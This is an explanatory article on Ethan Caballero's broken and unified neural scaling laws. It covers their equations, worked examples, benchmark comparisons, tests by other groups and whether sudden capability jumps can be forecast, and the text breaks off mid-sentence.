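# Ethan Caballero on scaling laws, sudden changes in AI capability, and alignment

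## Who Ethan Caballero is and what a broken neural scaling law says

Ethan Caballero is a machine learning researcher at Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal. He studies scaling laws, which are equations relating a model's performance to its compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). His best-known result is the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Two of the co-authors, Irina Rish and David Krueger, supervised his doctoral work, with Rish as primary supervisor since 2020. He was a master's student in spring 2022, when he gave a long podcast interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. The most recent paper, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), lists him at Mila and the University of Montreal;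 in 2022 his listed affiliations were Mila and McGill University. Online, people associate him with the slogan "scale is all you need". By his account, a Mila intern, Jordi Armengol-Estapé, made the first shirt carrying the slogan, Caballero tweeted it, and Rish started selling copies to fund more scaling. The slogan fits his outlook, since he argued on his 2023 conference slides for *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that the fastest path to beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI) is whatever scales best on every evaluation that matters.

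### Power laws, upstream and downstream

The basic observation behind scaling laws is an empirical one. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, puts it, a model's training loss (a measure of how badly it predicts its training material) falls predictably as model size, dataset size and compute grow, and it falls along a power law. A power law has the form

y = b·x^(−c)

where x is the quantity being increased and y is the error or loss. Every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor, 10^(−c). If c is 0.1, each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 21%, whether it takes x from a thousand to ten thousand or from a billion to ten billion.

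On ordinary axes this looks like a steep drop followed by a long flat stretch. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it, the same curve is a straight line with slope −c, because log y = log b − c·log x. The law is useful because researchers can fit the line to a few small, cheap training runs, then extend it to predict how a larger model will perform before anyone pays to train it.

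In practice most researchers add a constant:

y = a + b·x^(−c)

The constant a is the error that no amount of scale removes (some of the labels in the data may be wrong, for example). Caballero and colleagues trace this form back to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues on test error and training set size. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, call it M2 and describe it as perhaps the most commonly used in the literature.

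The variable y can measure either upstream or downstream performance. Upstream performance is performance on held-out data of the same kind the model saw in pretraining, its initial round of training. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that means predicting the next word. Downstream performance is performance on other data or tasks, such as the question-answering and reasoning benchmarks on which OpenAI tested GPT-3. Caballero considers downstream performance more important. In the Inside View interview, he said "we don't really care about upstream that much". Upstream loss was just the first thing anyone had learned to predict.

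Scaling laws are still usually used to predict upstream performance. In November 2026 Bu, Han and colleagues, in *Universal scaling law*, described standard scaling laws as largely restricted to the cross-entropy loss (the usual upstream measure for language models) at the end of training. Downstream scores have had a reputation for being hard to forecast reliably, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues dispute this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of benchmark accuracy well if the ratio of training tokens (word fragments) to parameters stays fixed. Caballero's complaint is about the downstream cases where the older equations can't work.

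### Two patterns the older equation cannot fit

The curve y = a + b·x^(−c), with b, c and x positive, has slope −b·c·x^(−c−1), which is always negative. That slope changes at a rate of b·c·(c+1)·x^(−c−2), which is always positive. So whatever positive values b and c take, the curve always falls, and each further unit of x lowers y by less than the one before.

Real curves break both rules. In double descent, error falls as a model grows, then rises over some range of sizes, then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues documented this in transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) trained to translate between languages. An equation whose predicted error can only fall can't represent the rise and at best averages over it.

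The other pattern is an inflection point on ordinary axes, where a curve falling faster and faster starts to level off, or the reverse. Caballero and colleagues found an example when they trained a very small, single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds at each size. As the training set grew, error fell slowly at first and then much faster. Under the older equation, the first examples should have reduced error the most.

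Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in arithmetic in one of the simplest learning problems. They scattered points at random over a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled each point by which side of a plane it fell on, flipped 20% of the labels, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard straight-line classifier) to growing samples. With tiny samples the classifier did little better than guessing. It then improved quickly, and its error began to follow a power law only after that. Because they had flipped the labels themselves, they knew the true error floor was 0.2 and could check each equation against it. M2 estimated the floor accurately only when they fitted it to data entirely from the last stage.

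Their remedy was a new form, M4:

(y − y∞) / (y0 − y)^α = β·x^(−c)

Here y0 is the error of random guessing, y∞ is the floor, and α controls how far the curve departs from a plain power law (at α = 0 the formula reduces to M2). The curve is S-shaped. For example, with α = 1, β = 1, c = 2, a guessing error of 3/4 and a floor of 1/4, the formula simplifies to y = 1/4 + 1/(2·(1 + x²)). This curve starts flat, drops, and levels off, with an inflection point at x ≈ 0.58.

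So M4 can express an inflection but not a reversal, because solving its equation for x gives exactly one x for each value of y. A curve that went down and came back up would pass through the same y at two different values of x. The other forms in use at the time, a power law without a floor (M1) and a variant known as M3, can express neither pattern.

### The equation

The BNSL handles both by letting the power law change its exponent along the way:

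y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together", with one bracket for each break from i = 1 to n. A break is a place where the curve, on logarithmic axes, passes from one nearly straight segment to another of different slope. The constants have the following jobs:

- a is the floor, as before.
- b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, changing b slides the whole thing up or down.
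- c0 is the steepness of the first segment. If a model starts out guessing at random, the first segment is flat, so c0 = 0 and b is the random-guessing score minus a.
- d_i is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- c_i is the change in steepness at break i. The changes add up, so the exponent is c0 on the first segment, c0 + c1 on the next, and so on.
- f_i is the sharpness constant. The smaller it is, the more abrupt the break.

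The equation has three constants for the basic curve and three more for each break, or 3 + 3n in total. When n = 0, the product disappears, leaving the older equation. Caballero and colleagues allow x to be nearly anything a lab might increase (compute, parameters, training data, training steps, context length, or upstream performance) and y to be nearly any score, from error rate to the Elo rating of a game-playing system.

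Suppose f = 0.1, so that 1/f = 10. When x is well below d, the ratio x/d is less than one, and raising it to the tenth power makes it negligible, so the bracket is effectively 1. When x is well above d, the ratio to the tenth power is so large that the 1 can be ignored. The bracket becomes (x/d)^(1/f) raised to the power −c1·f. The two f's cancel, leaving (x/d)^(−c1), an ordinary power law that adds c1 to the steepness. So f has no effect far from the break and only sets how wide the transition is. At x = d/2, (x/d)^(1/f) is about 0.001 if f is 0.1, but 0.5 if f is 1. A smooth break therefore bends the curve well before x reaches d, which is why f is so important for forecasting.

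For example, let a = 0, b = 1 and c0 = 0.1, with one break at d = 10^6, where c1 = 0.4 and f = 0.1. Here x is the number of training examples and y is the error.

| x | Error with the break | Error if the first segment simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| 10^6 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| 10^8 | 0.025 | 0.158 |

The two curves are indistinguishable up to 10^4. Beyond the break the exponent is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error about tenfold. Before the break, the same increase cut the error by little more than a third. A straight line fitted to the early points and extended to 10^8 would give an error about six times too high.

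The same example has an inflection on ordinary axes. Going from 500,000 to a million examples lowers the error by about 0.025, and the next 500,000 lower it by about 0.039. The older equation cannot produce a second drop larger than the first for the same amount of added data. The S-shaped M4 curve from the previous section is also a BNSL, with a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c0 = 0 and a single break at d = 1, where c1 = 2 and f = 1/2.

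### Negative breaks and reversals

When c_i is mildly negative, the curve is flatter past the break, so improvement continues more slowly. Language models seem to do this during training. *Language model scaling laws and zero-sum learning*, from Capital One, describes how the loss abruptly starts to improve more slowly, with nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes before and after the slowdown. Larger models reach the slowdown at a lower loss and improve faster after it.

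If c_i is negative enough to outweigh the exponent before the break, the exponent changes sign and the error rises. With c1 changed to −0.3 in the example above, the exponent past 10^6 is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the error grows as x^0.2. A second break at 10^8, with c2 = 0.6 and the same sharpness, brings the exponent to 0.4, and the error falls again. The error is 0.398 at 10^4, 0.256 at 10^6, 0.605 at 10^8 and 0.100 at 10^10. This pattern of falling, rising and falling again is double descent, and here it takes two breaks to produce. Caballero and colleagues likewise used two breaks for one of the translation curves from Nakkiran's group.

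The upward turn in this example is probably too sharp to be realistic, though, at least if Caballero's later work is right. In 2026 Caballero and colleagues reported that reversals "always seem" to follow a plain sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising:

y = b·x^(−c0) + g·x^h

This sum is still a BNSL with one break, but f is no longer free. It has to equal 1/(c0 + h), which is one divided by the size of the change in steepness. For a change of 0.3, f would be about 3.3, not 0.1, and the turn would spread over several orders of magnitude. The 2026 equation ties the sharpness of a reversal, which the 2022 equation left open, to the size of the reversal. It keeps a free f for many of the other breaks. The group noticed this regularity in its data and has not derived it, so a counterexample could still turn up.

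### Where the form came from

Astrophysicists commonly use equations equivalent to the smoothly broken power law to model physical phenomena. Caballero and colleagues credit that literature for the idea of trying such equations on neural networks.

There was a precedent within machine learning as well. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied fine-tuning, in which developers take a model pretrained on one kind of data (English text, say) and train it further on another (Python code). They found that pretraining is worth a certain amount of extra fine-tuning data, and that this amount follows a power law in both the number of parameters N and the size of the fine-tuning dataset D_F. Substituting it into an earlier scaling law gave them

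L ≈ [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/(k·D_F^α·N^β)]^(α_D)

where L is the loss and the remaining letters are constants. For a fixed D_F, the square bracket holds two different powers of N. One dominates when the model is small and the other when it is large, and the handover between them is a smooth break. As a function of N the expression has five independent constants. Add a floor and there are six, the same number as in a BNSL with one break, and Caballero and colleagues accept that the two are then equally expressive.

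They also list what was missing, and the list seems fair. The 2021 equation has a break only in the number of parameters. Hernandez and colleagues derived it by substitution and never fitted it to data. They headed it a "potential" unified law and listed a predictive equation of that sort as future work. They did not discuss curves with several breaks, or say that the form could do anything the usual power law couldn't. The 2022 paper added the general family and a large amount of testing.

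The testing matters because the family is so flexible. Caballero and colleagues say that, with enough segments, a BNSL can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so a close fit by itself is weak evidence for the equation. Each extra break also adds three constants to estimate, and measurements at large scale are expensive. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few largest points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the set-aside points. They find that the number needed is often quite small. Most of their plots cover the region around a single break, and for every plot they also keep some still larger points out of the fitting to check the curve's predictions.

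## How accurately his equations extrapolate

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued in 2022 that a scaling law is only useful if it extrapolates. They complained that earlier researchers had generally reported how well an equation matched the data it was fitted to. They released a benchmark of measured scaling curves for fitting an equation to the smaller scales and checking its predictions at the larger ones. Caballero and colleagues used this benchmark for the main test of BNSL.

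### The 2022 benchmark

The image part of the benchmark has 72 curves from six models, a smaller and a larger version each of BiT residual networks, MLP mixers and vision transformers. Each curve plots a model's error rate against the number of images used to pretrain it. The error rate is measured on one of four other image datasets, after the model is given 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each category. The language part has 20 curves, which cover machine translation, next-word prediction and five tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

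The measure of accuracy is root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted scores at the held-out points. When RMSLE is small, it is close to a typical percentage error, so an RMSLE of 0.03 means the predictions typically miss by about 3%.

Caballero's group compared its equation with the four older forms, M1 to M4. Alabdulmohsin's group, which devised M4, supplied the figures for all four, so the comparison doesn't depend on how carefully Caballero's group fitted the older forms.

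BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 image tasks (69.44%), and M4 came next with 13.89%. BNSL was also best on 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%), where no other functional form was best on more than 10%.

BNSL won some comparisons by a wide margin. On ImageNet with ten examples per category, using the larger BiT network, its error was 0.0067, and the next best form, M4, had 0.0306. It also clearly lost others. On Caltech101 with 25 examples per category, using the smaller MLP mixer, its error was 0.193, while M1, M2 and M3 tied at 0.083.

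That loss is part of a pattern across datasets, with BNSL best on 16 of the 18 curves for Birds 200 and 15 of the 18 for ImageNet, but on only 11 for CIFAR-100 and 8 for Caltech101. Caballero and colleagues base their explanation for the Caltech101 failures on "eyeballing" the plots. They say the largest point available for fitting lay near or before a break, and there were too few points for the fitting software to distinguish a real break from noise.

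The number of wins also doesn't show how large they were. Over all 72 image curves, the published errors average about 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than 50 wins to 10 suggests. The tasks also overlap considerably, since ten of the 20 language curves come from five BIG-Bench tasks counted twice, with one and with two worked examples in the prompt, all for the same 262-million-parameter model.

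### Choosing breaks and dropping early points

Software fitting a BNSL can get stuck on a poor curve if its starting guess is bad, so Caballero and colleagues first try a coarse grid of values for the constants. The best combination becomes the starting point for a standard curve-fitting routine, which adjusts the constants to minimise the squared logarithmic error. They choose the number of breaks using a few set-aside points (a validation set).

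They use the same method to decide whether to drop early points, a step they call cropping. Suppose a curve has a very sharp break followed by a very smooth one. Well past the sharp break, the curve follows a new exponent, and points from before the break carry almost no information about that exponent. Those points can be deleted and a single break fitted to the rest, which leaves three fewer constants to estimate. To choose where to cut, they try several places and keep the one that gives the lowest error on the validation points.

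Cropping isn't always right. In one of their examples, on distillation (training a model to reproduce another model's behaviour), only one fitted point lies beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the prediction has to use the points before the break.

### Does flexibility explain the results?

A BNSL with enough segments can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues answer that they judge the equation on points held out from the fit.

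This is a good answer for the benchmark. An equation that is too flexible fits noise, which should make its predictions at larger scales worse. That may be what happened on Caltech101, but the extra constants improved the predictions on most of the other curves.

The reply is weaker for the rest of the 2022 paper. More than two dozen appendices apply BNSL to other settings, from robotics to speech recognition to the forces inside molecules. Caballero and colleagues took many of these curves from figures in other groups' papers. Most of the plots show only the region around a single break, so they don't test prediction over a long history with several breaks. Only one of these appendices reports the error of a rival equation. It covers image models trained with the best use of each compute budget. On one task, BNSL has an error of 0.0088 against 0.0147 for M3. On the other, the errors are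 0.0054 and 0.0057, a gap far smaller than the stated margin of error.

Some of the curves also have very few points. The one for context length (how much text a model can take in at once) has four, and Caballero and his coauthors held out at least one of them to test the prediction. A BNSL with one break has six constants, and infinitely many combinations of six constants pass through three points, so a good prediction there is weak evidence. For GPT-3, they fitted curves to seven model sizes and checked them against an eighth. They say that they included examples where the noise was low enough for seven points to suffice, and that many other tasks would need considerably more. The GPT-3 plots therefore show that BNSL can work on such data, but not how often it does.

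The paper's boldest claim is that BNSL extrapolates accurately to scales over 100,000 times larger than those used for fitting. The evidence is one curve with one held-out point, GPT-4. The data come from the first figure of OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which plots how well each model predicts text in OpenAI's internal code. Caballero and colleagues count this as downstream performance, but it is a next-word prediction loss, the kind of measure that older equations predict best. They did not fit any other equation to this curve for comparison. OpenAI had published the figure to show that an ordinary power law, fitted to the smaller models, predicted GPT-4's loss. BNSL also predicted it accurately, so the example gives no reason to prefer BNSL to the simpler equation.

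### An equation for several quantities at once

BNSL describes what happens when one quantity grows. In practice, a lab changes the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of training steps and settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) together. In May 2026, Caballero and colleagues published the unified neural scaling law (UNSL) to cover this case. The full equation is long, but it can be built up in stages.

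The first stage is a break in more than one quantity. For parameters N and dataset size D, with one break, it is

K(N, D) = b·N^(−p)·D^(−q) · (1 + (N^u·D^v/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

Well before the break, the bracket is close to 1 and the error falls as N^(−p)·D^(−q). Well after it, if f is positive, the exponents become −(p + u) and −(q + v). The break occurs where N^u·D^v = d, so the amount of data at which it occurs depends on the number of parameters, and vice versa. If u = 0.2 and v = 0.4, for example, a model with a hundred times more parameters reaches the break with a tenth of the data. Each additional break multiplies the expression by another bracket.

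The second stage adds bottlenecks:

R = K(N, D) + K(N) + K(D)

Each K has its own constants. If D grows without limit while N stays fixed, the terms containing D vanish and K(N) remains, because a small model's size limits its performance however much data it is trained on. The usual formula for language models, y = a + b1·N^(−c1) + b2·D^(−c2), is a special case with only a floor and two unbroken bottleneck terms.

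Next comes a ceiling, since a model that has learned nothing does no worse than some limit, often the error of random guessing. UNSL replaces R with

C(R) = 1/(1/R + 1/A)

where A is the ceiling. With A = 0.9, an R of 0.01 gives 0.0099, which is almost unchanged, while an R of 100 gives 0.89.

The remaining stages handle things that can do harm. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely learns, and if it is too high, training goes wrong. UNSL represents this with an opposing term H, which rises with the learning rate:

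Q = C(R) + H, where H = 1/(R′ + 1/A′)

R′ has the same form as R but its own constants. As the learning rate grows, R′ falls, so H rises until it levels off at A′. Adding a rising term to a falling one produces a minimum. As a simple example, if the error is 0.0001/λ + λ for learning rate λ, the lowest error is 0.02, at λ = 0.01. A learning rate ten times higher or lower gives an error of about 0.1.

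Overfitting, where a model memorises its training data at the expense of new cases, gets an opposing term of the same kind:

y = a0 + C(Q + O), where O = 1/(Q′ + 1/A″)

Here a0 is the floor, and the outer ceiling applies only to scores that have a maximum, such as error rates. O matters when training uses the same data more than once. Q′ contains its own learning-rate term, so a learning rate that is much too high makes Q′ larger and O smaller. A badly chosen learning rate therefore interferes with memorising as well as useful learning.

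Fitting the equation takes 20 random starts of 20,000 steps each. The number of breaks is again chosen using a validation set, as is the strength of a penalty on large exponents. The fitted equation can also be solved for the combination of parameters, steps and settings that gives the lowest error for a fixed compute budget.

### The 2026 results

UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and eight of nine language tasks. One of the equations compared with it was the data-constrained form (DC), which Muennighoff and colleagues designed in 2023 for language models that train repeatedly on limited data. In DC, each repetition of the data helps less than the one before but never makes the model worse.

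The other main equations in the comparison were simplified versions of UNSL. A1 has only the multi-quantity break. A2 adds the bottlenecks and the floor, A3 adds ceilings and the learning-rate term, and the full UNSL adds the overfitting term. The image column below shows the average of the published errors for the 21 tasks with two varying quantities. The language column covers the one language task with three varying quantities.

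| Form | Image tasks, average error | Three-variable language task, error |
|---|---|---|
| DC | 0.446 | 0.0624 |
| A1 | 0.029 | 0.0200 |
| A2 | 0.021 | 0.0196 |
| A3 | 0.018 | 0.0149 |
| UNSL | 0.016 | 0.0078 |

The wide margin over DC on images is weak evidence for UNSL, since DC was built for language-model loss and has no ceiling at the error of random guessing. The cut-down versions, A1, A2 and A3, provide a much harder comparison, and one that bears directly on the flexibility objection. Caballero and colleagues show that all four equations, given enough breaks, can approximate any positive continuous surface arbitrarily closely. If only flexibility mattered, they should do about equally well, but the error falls as the equation gains structure, which suggests that the structure matches something real about how networks scale.

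The two equations are equally expressive in the limit of many breaks, but they may not be with only a few. A further experiment therefore gave both the same number of constants. Caballero and colleagues trained a small network while varying the learning rate, the spread of its initial weights and the number of steps. UNSL and a version without the opposing terms fitted the training points about equally well, with errors of 0.035 and 0.038, but on the held-out points UNSL had an error of 0.051 and the other version 0.081. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the opposing terms are right, though it comes from a single toy problem.

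The 88.89% figure for language is weaker evidence than it appears. The nine tasks come from only four collections of training runs, scored in different ways. In eight of the tasks, the models never repeat data, so the overfitting term drops out and UNSL becomes identical to A3. Only the three-variable task tests the whole equation on language, and there UNSL has about half the error of A3.

### Tests by other groups

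Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough outside test of BNSL in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Their own method, NSL-PFN, uses a transformer instead of a fixed equation. They trained it on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves to continue a curve from its early points. Many of the curves had random breaks, an idea taken from BNSL, and some had rising stretches. NSL-PFN gives a range of likely outcomes rather than the single line that a fitted BNSL gives.

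They compared the methods on the 2022 benchmark and three other collections: 24 curves from small GPT-style models, 192 from ColPret (a large set of language-model training runs), and 16 showing double descent. The table gives the average RMSLE.

| Curves | Number | M4 | BNSL | NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image benchmark | 72 | 0.0415 | 0.0406 | 0.0280 |
| Language benchmark and small GPT models | 44 | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0194 |
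| ColPret | 192 | 0.0410 | 0.0998 | 0.0271 |
| Double descent | 16 | 0.0910 | 0.0468 | 0.0335 |

On double descent, BNSL has roughly half the error of M4, the only older form that can turn upward. On ColPret, BNSL does worse than all four older forms, including the plain power law M1 (0.0732), possibly because noise along a training run can look like a break.

The image row is the most awkward for Caballero because BNSL's average error has risen from about 0.032 in 2022 to 0.0406, while M4's is unchanged, so BNSL's advantage has almost gone. Lee and colleagues obtained the BNSL code from Caballero's group, but it lacked the steps for choosing breaks and cropping, and they got no reply when they asked for clarification. They built their own versions from the description in the paper. Cropping raised the image error from 0.0406 to 0.0576, so they left it out. The 2022 figures may well be correct,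 but they seem to depend on fitting choices that an outside group could not reproduce from the paper and the code.

Lee and colleagues also point to a structural weakness in BNSL. If the last fitted segment is rising, BNSL predicts that the error will rise forever, whereas in known cases of double descent it eventually falls again. NSL-PFN has the expectation of a later fall built in. This is a fair advantage if future curves resemble past ones, but Lee and colleagues adjusted their artificial curves by hand to look like real ones, so results on familiar data may overstate how well the method extrapolates.

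*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests BNSL on a different problem, predicting a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss. The paper's own method, NeuNeu, is a neural network that uses the loss on individual tokens and the model's earlier accuracy. BNSL had a lower error than the commonly used S-shaped logistic curve on four of ten groups of tasks and a higher error on the other six. NeuNeu was best on every group except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where BNSL was slightly better.

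When Hu and colleagues tested BNSL and the logistic curve on model families outside the training data, the errors were around four times higher than on new runs of familiar models. In the comparison with NeuNeu, BNSL had the advantage of receiving the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. But NeuNeu saw the first fifth of each new run, while BNSL had to apply a curve fitted to other models. The result is a reason for caution about applying a fitted BNSL to a different model family, but it is less relevant to extending a curve within the same family.

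Neither group tested UNSL. Some curves that bend may not need either of Caballero's equations, though. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict the results of a robot's actions. They found that a simpler equation predicted the models' error well beyond the scale at which they fitted it:

L = A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E

where C is compute and E is the floor. The exponent drifts steadily as compute grows, so on logarithmic axes the curve above the floor is a parabola, which bends everywhere a little and has no break at all. It needs four constants, two fewer than a BNSL with one break.

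## Whether sudden changes can be predicted in advance

In 2022 two groups reported that language models can gain abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities often aren't. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected many more examples. According to Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), performance in such cases stays trivial over a range of compute and then rises sharply, at a point nobody knows how to predict.

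In his spring 2022 interview with The Inside View, Caballero described the Anthropic group's position on sudden changes as "We can't predict it" and replied, "nah, I don't believe". His paper later that year was more qualified. He and his colleagues extrapolated performance on a task considered unpredictable, but only with data from beyond the point where the sudden change began.

### What counts as emergence

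Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In a passage that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes, they add that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted it. This builds unpredictability into the definition. If an equation predicted such an ability, the ability would no longer count as emergent, so the claim that emergence is unpredictable would still be true.

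Caballero and colleagues instead define emergence as any scaling behaviour with more than zero breaks, and they apply the same definition to "breakthroughs" and "phase transitions". Whether emergence can be predicted is then an empirical question. Emergence can also vary in degree, since a fitted BNSL gives each break's location, change in steepness and sharpness. The most extreme cases combine a large change in steepness with a sharp break (a small f).

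The drawback of counting any break in a scaling curve as emergence is that almost everything qualifies. If small models guess at random on a benchmark and larger ones improve, the curve has a break where the flat part ends. In *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a LessWrong post with extracts from a second interview, Caballero said that most problems people care about usually have one break. Every plot in the 2022 paper has at least one, so they all count as emergence. The point in training where a language model's loss starts to fall more slowly also counts, though people wouldn't normally call that a new ability. A successful forecast of "emergence" in this sense may therefore only predict a gentle bend, whereas the dispute with Ganguli and Wei is about sharp ones.

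The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because some researchers use "emergence" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, such as analogical reasoning, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Fitting a BNSL requires scores measured at several scales, so a BNSL can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

### Whether the metric causes the jump

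In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer earns credit. If the tokens are independent, the expected score is p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the score from 0.1% to 2.8%, which looks like no progress on most plots. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 moves it from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer's group replotted results using continuous measures, the curves were mostly smooth.

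If every jump worked this way, forecasters could predict them fairly easily by extrapolating p, which is smooth, and raising it to the tenth power. But Schaeffer's group allowed that some discontinuities could be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes this concession and reports several discontinuities in continuous measures. Caballero's group also found two breaks in the curve when they plotted the addition model's cross-entropy, a continuous measure, against training steps, even with more than 600 seeds averaged at each point.

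Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that abilities appear once pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with continuous metrics. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. On a task of repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, though earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The jump coincided with the model learning attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. Copying the new patterns into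 the checkpoint from before the jump recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had changed internally.

So the metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, takes the same position. Irregular curves also remain common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance varies with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

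### Single runs and averages

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both views. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token.

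They found similar clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% material from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Some runs scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The low cluster disappeared with more MMLU material or a larger model.

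This complicates Caballero's approach, because his addition curve is an average over more than 1,000 runs per point. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, the average is 50%, though no run scores near that. A lab that trains one large model needs to know how likely the run is to succeed and how well the model will perform if it succeeds, and a BNSL fitted to the average gives neither number.

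However, the same experiments show why training with many random seeds might help. In the addition task, the first successful runs appeared at sizes well below the one at which a typical run succeeds. Training hundreds of small models would therefore give advance warning of the ability, which training one at each size probably would not. This warning is limited, though, because the successful cluster itself appeared abruptly, once a model had three layers or two attention heads per layer.

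### The addition and parity experiments

Caballero's main evidence on predictability comes from the four-digit addition task. The curve has a break at about 415 training examples, after which error falls along a steeper power law. Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate it accurately only if the fitted points included some with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to only about 1.4 times those 720 examples. They therefore predicted how the steeper segment would continue once it was well under way, but not that it would begin.

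To see how much of the problem was noise, they generated noise-free points from the fitted equation and tried to recover the curve from them, which imitates having infinitely many seeds. They still needed points up to at least 415, almost exactly where the break is. Noise therefore explains the gap between 415 and 720, but removing all of it gave essentially no warning before the break.

They draw three conclusions:

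- If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, there is a limit to how far below it the fitted points can stop, even with infinitely many training runs.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, no current method can extrapolate past it.
- Once the fitted points extend well past a sharp break, the data from before it are often useless, which is why they crop.

The second matters most for the dispute. It means that every accurate BNSL forecast depends on the unstated assumption that no further sharp break lies between the data and the scale of interest, and the equation provides no way to check this.

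In 2026 Caballero and colleagues returned to the question with a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 bits, and the answer depends on whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The network has to learn which of the 91,390 possible sets of four bits matters. For the first few hundred training steps, neither loss nor error visibly improves. The researchers trained small networks of different widths and averaged more than 100 seeds per point. They found that UNSL, their equation for several quantities at once, extrapolated accurately despite the flat stretch. A noiseless simulation again showed that an accurate forecast needs fitted points close to every break it crosses.

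Having several quantities gives a forecaster more ways to get data close to a break. In a plot of model size against training steps, a break is a line, and the distance that matters is the shortest one between that line and the region the fitted points span. A lab might reach the line with small models trained for many steps, then predict where larger models will reach it. This would be an advantage over BNSL, but so far the evidence for it comes from a toy problem.

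### Why sharpness matters so much

The worked example from the first section shows why the data must come so close to the break. The error in that example first falls as x^(−0.1), then a break at d = 10^6, with c1 = 0.4, steepens the fall to x^(−0.5). The table shows how much the break already lowers the error before x reaches d, compared with continuing the first segment.

| Sharpness constant f | At x = 10^5 | At x = 5 × 10^5 | At the break, x = 10^6 |
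|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth) | 3.7% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 0.1 (sharp) | 4 parts in a trillion | 0.004% | 2.7% |

At x = 10^5, a tenth of the way to the break, the smooth version (f = 1) has a visible effect and the sharp version (f = 0.1) has practically none. If individual runs vary by about 10% from seed to seed, a forecaster who wants the effect to be three standard errors in size needs about 64 runs at that point for the smooth version and more than 10^21 for the sharp one. The sharp version still needs about 59 million runs halfway to the break and about 120 at the break itself.

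For an even sharper break, with f = 0.05, the effect at x = 10^5 is about 2 parts in 10^22. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the effect even if the data had no noise.

Detecting that a break is coming is also easier than working out where it is. Well before the break, the bracket in the equation is approximately

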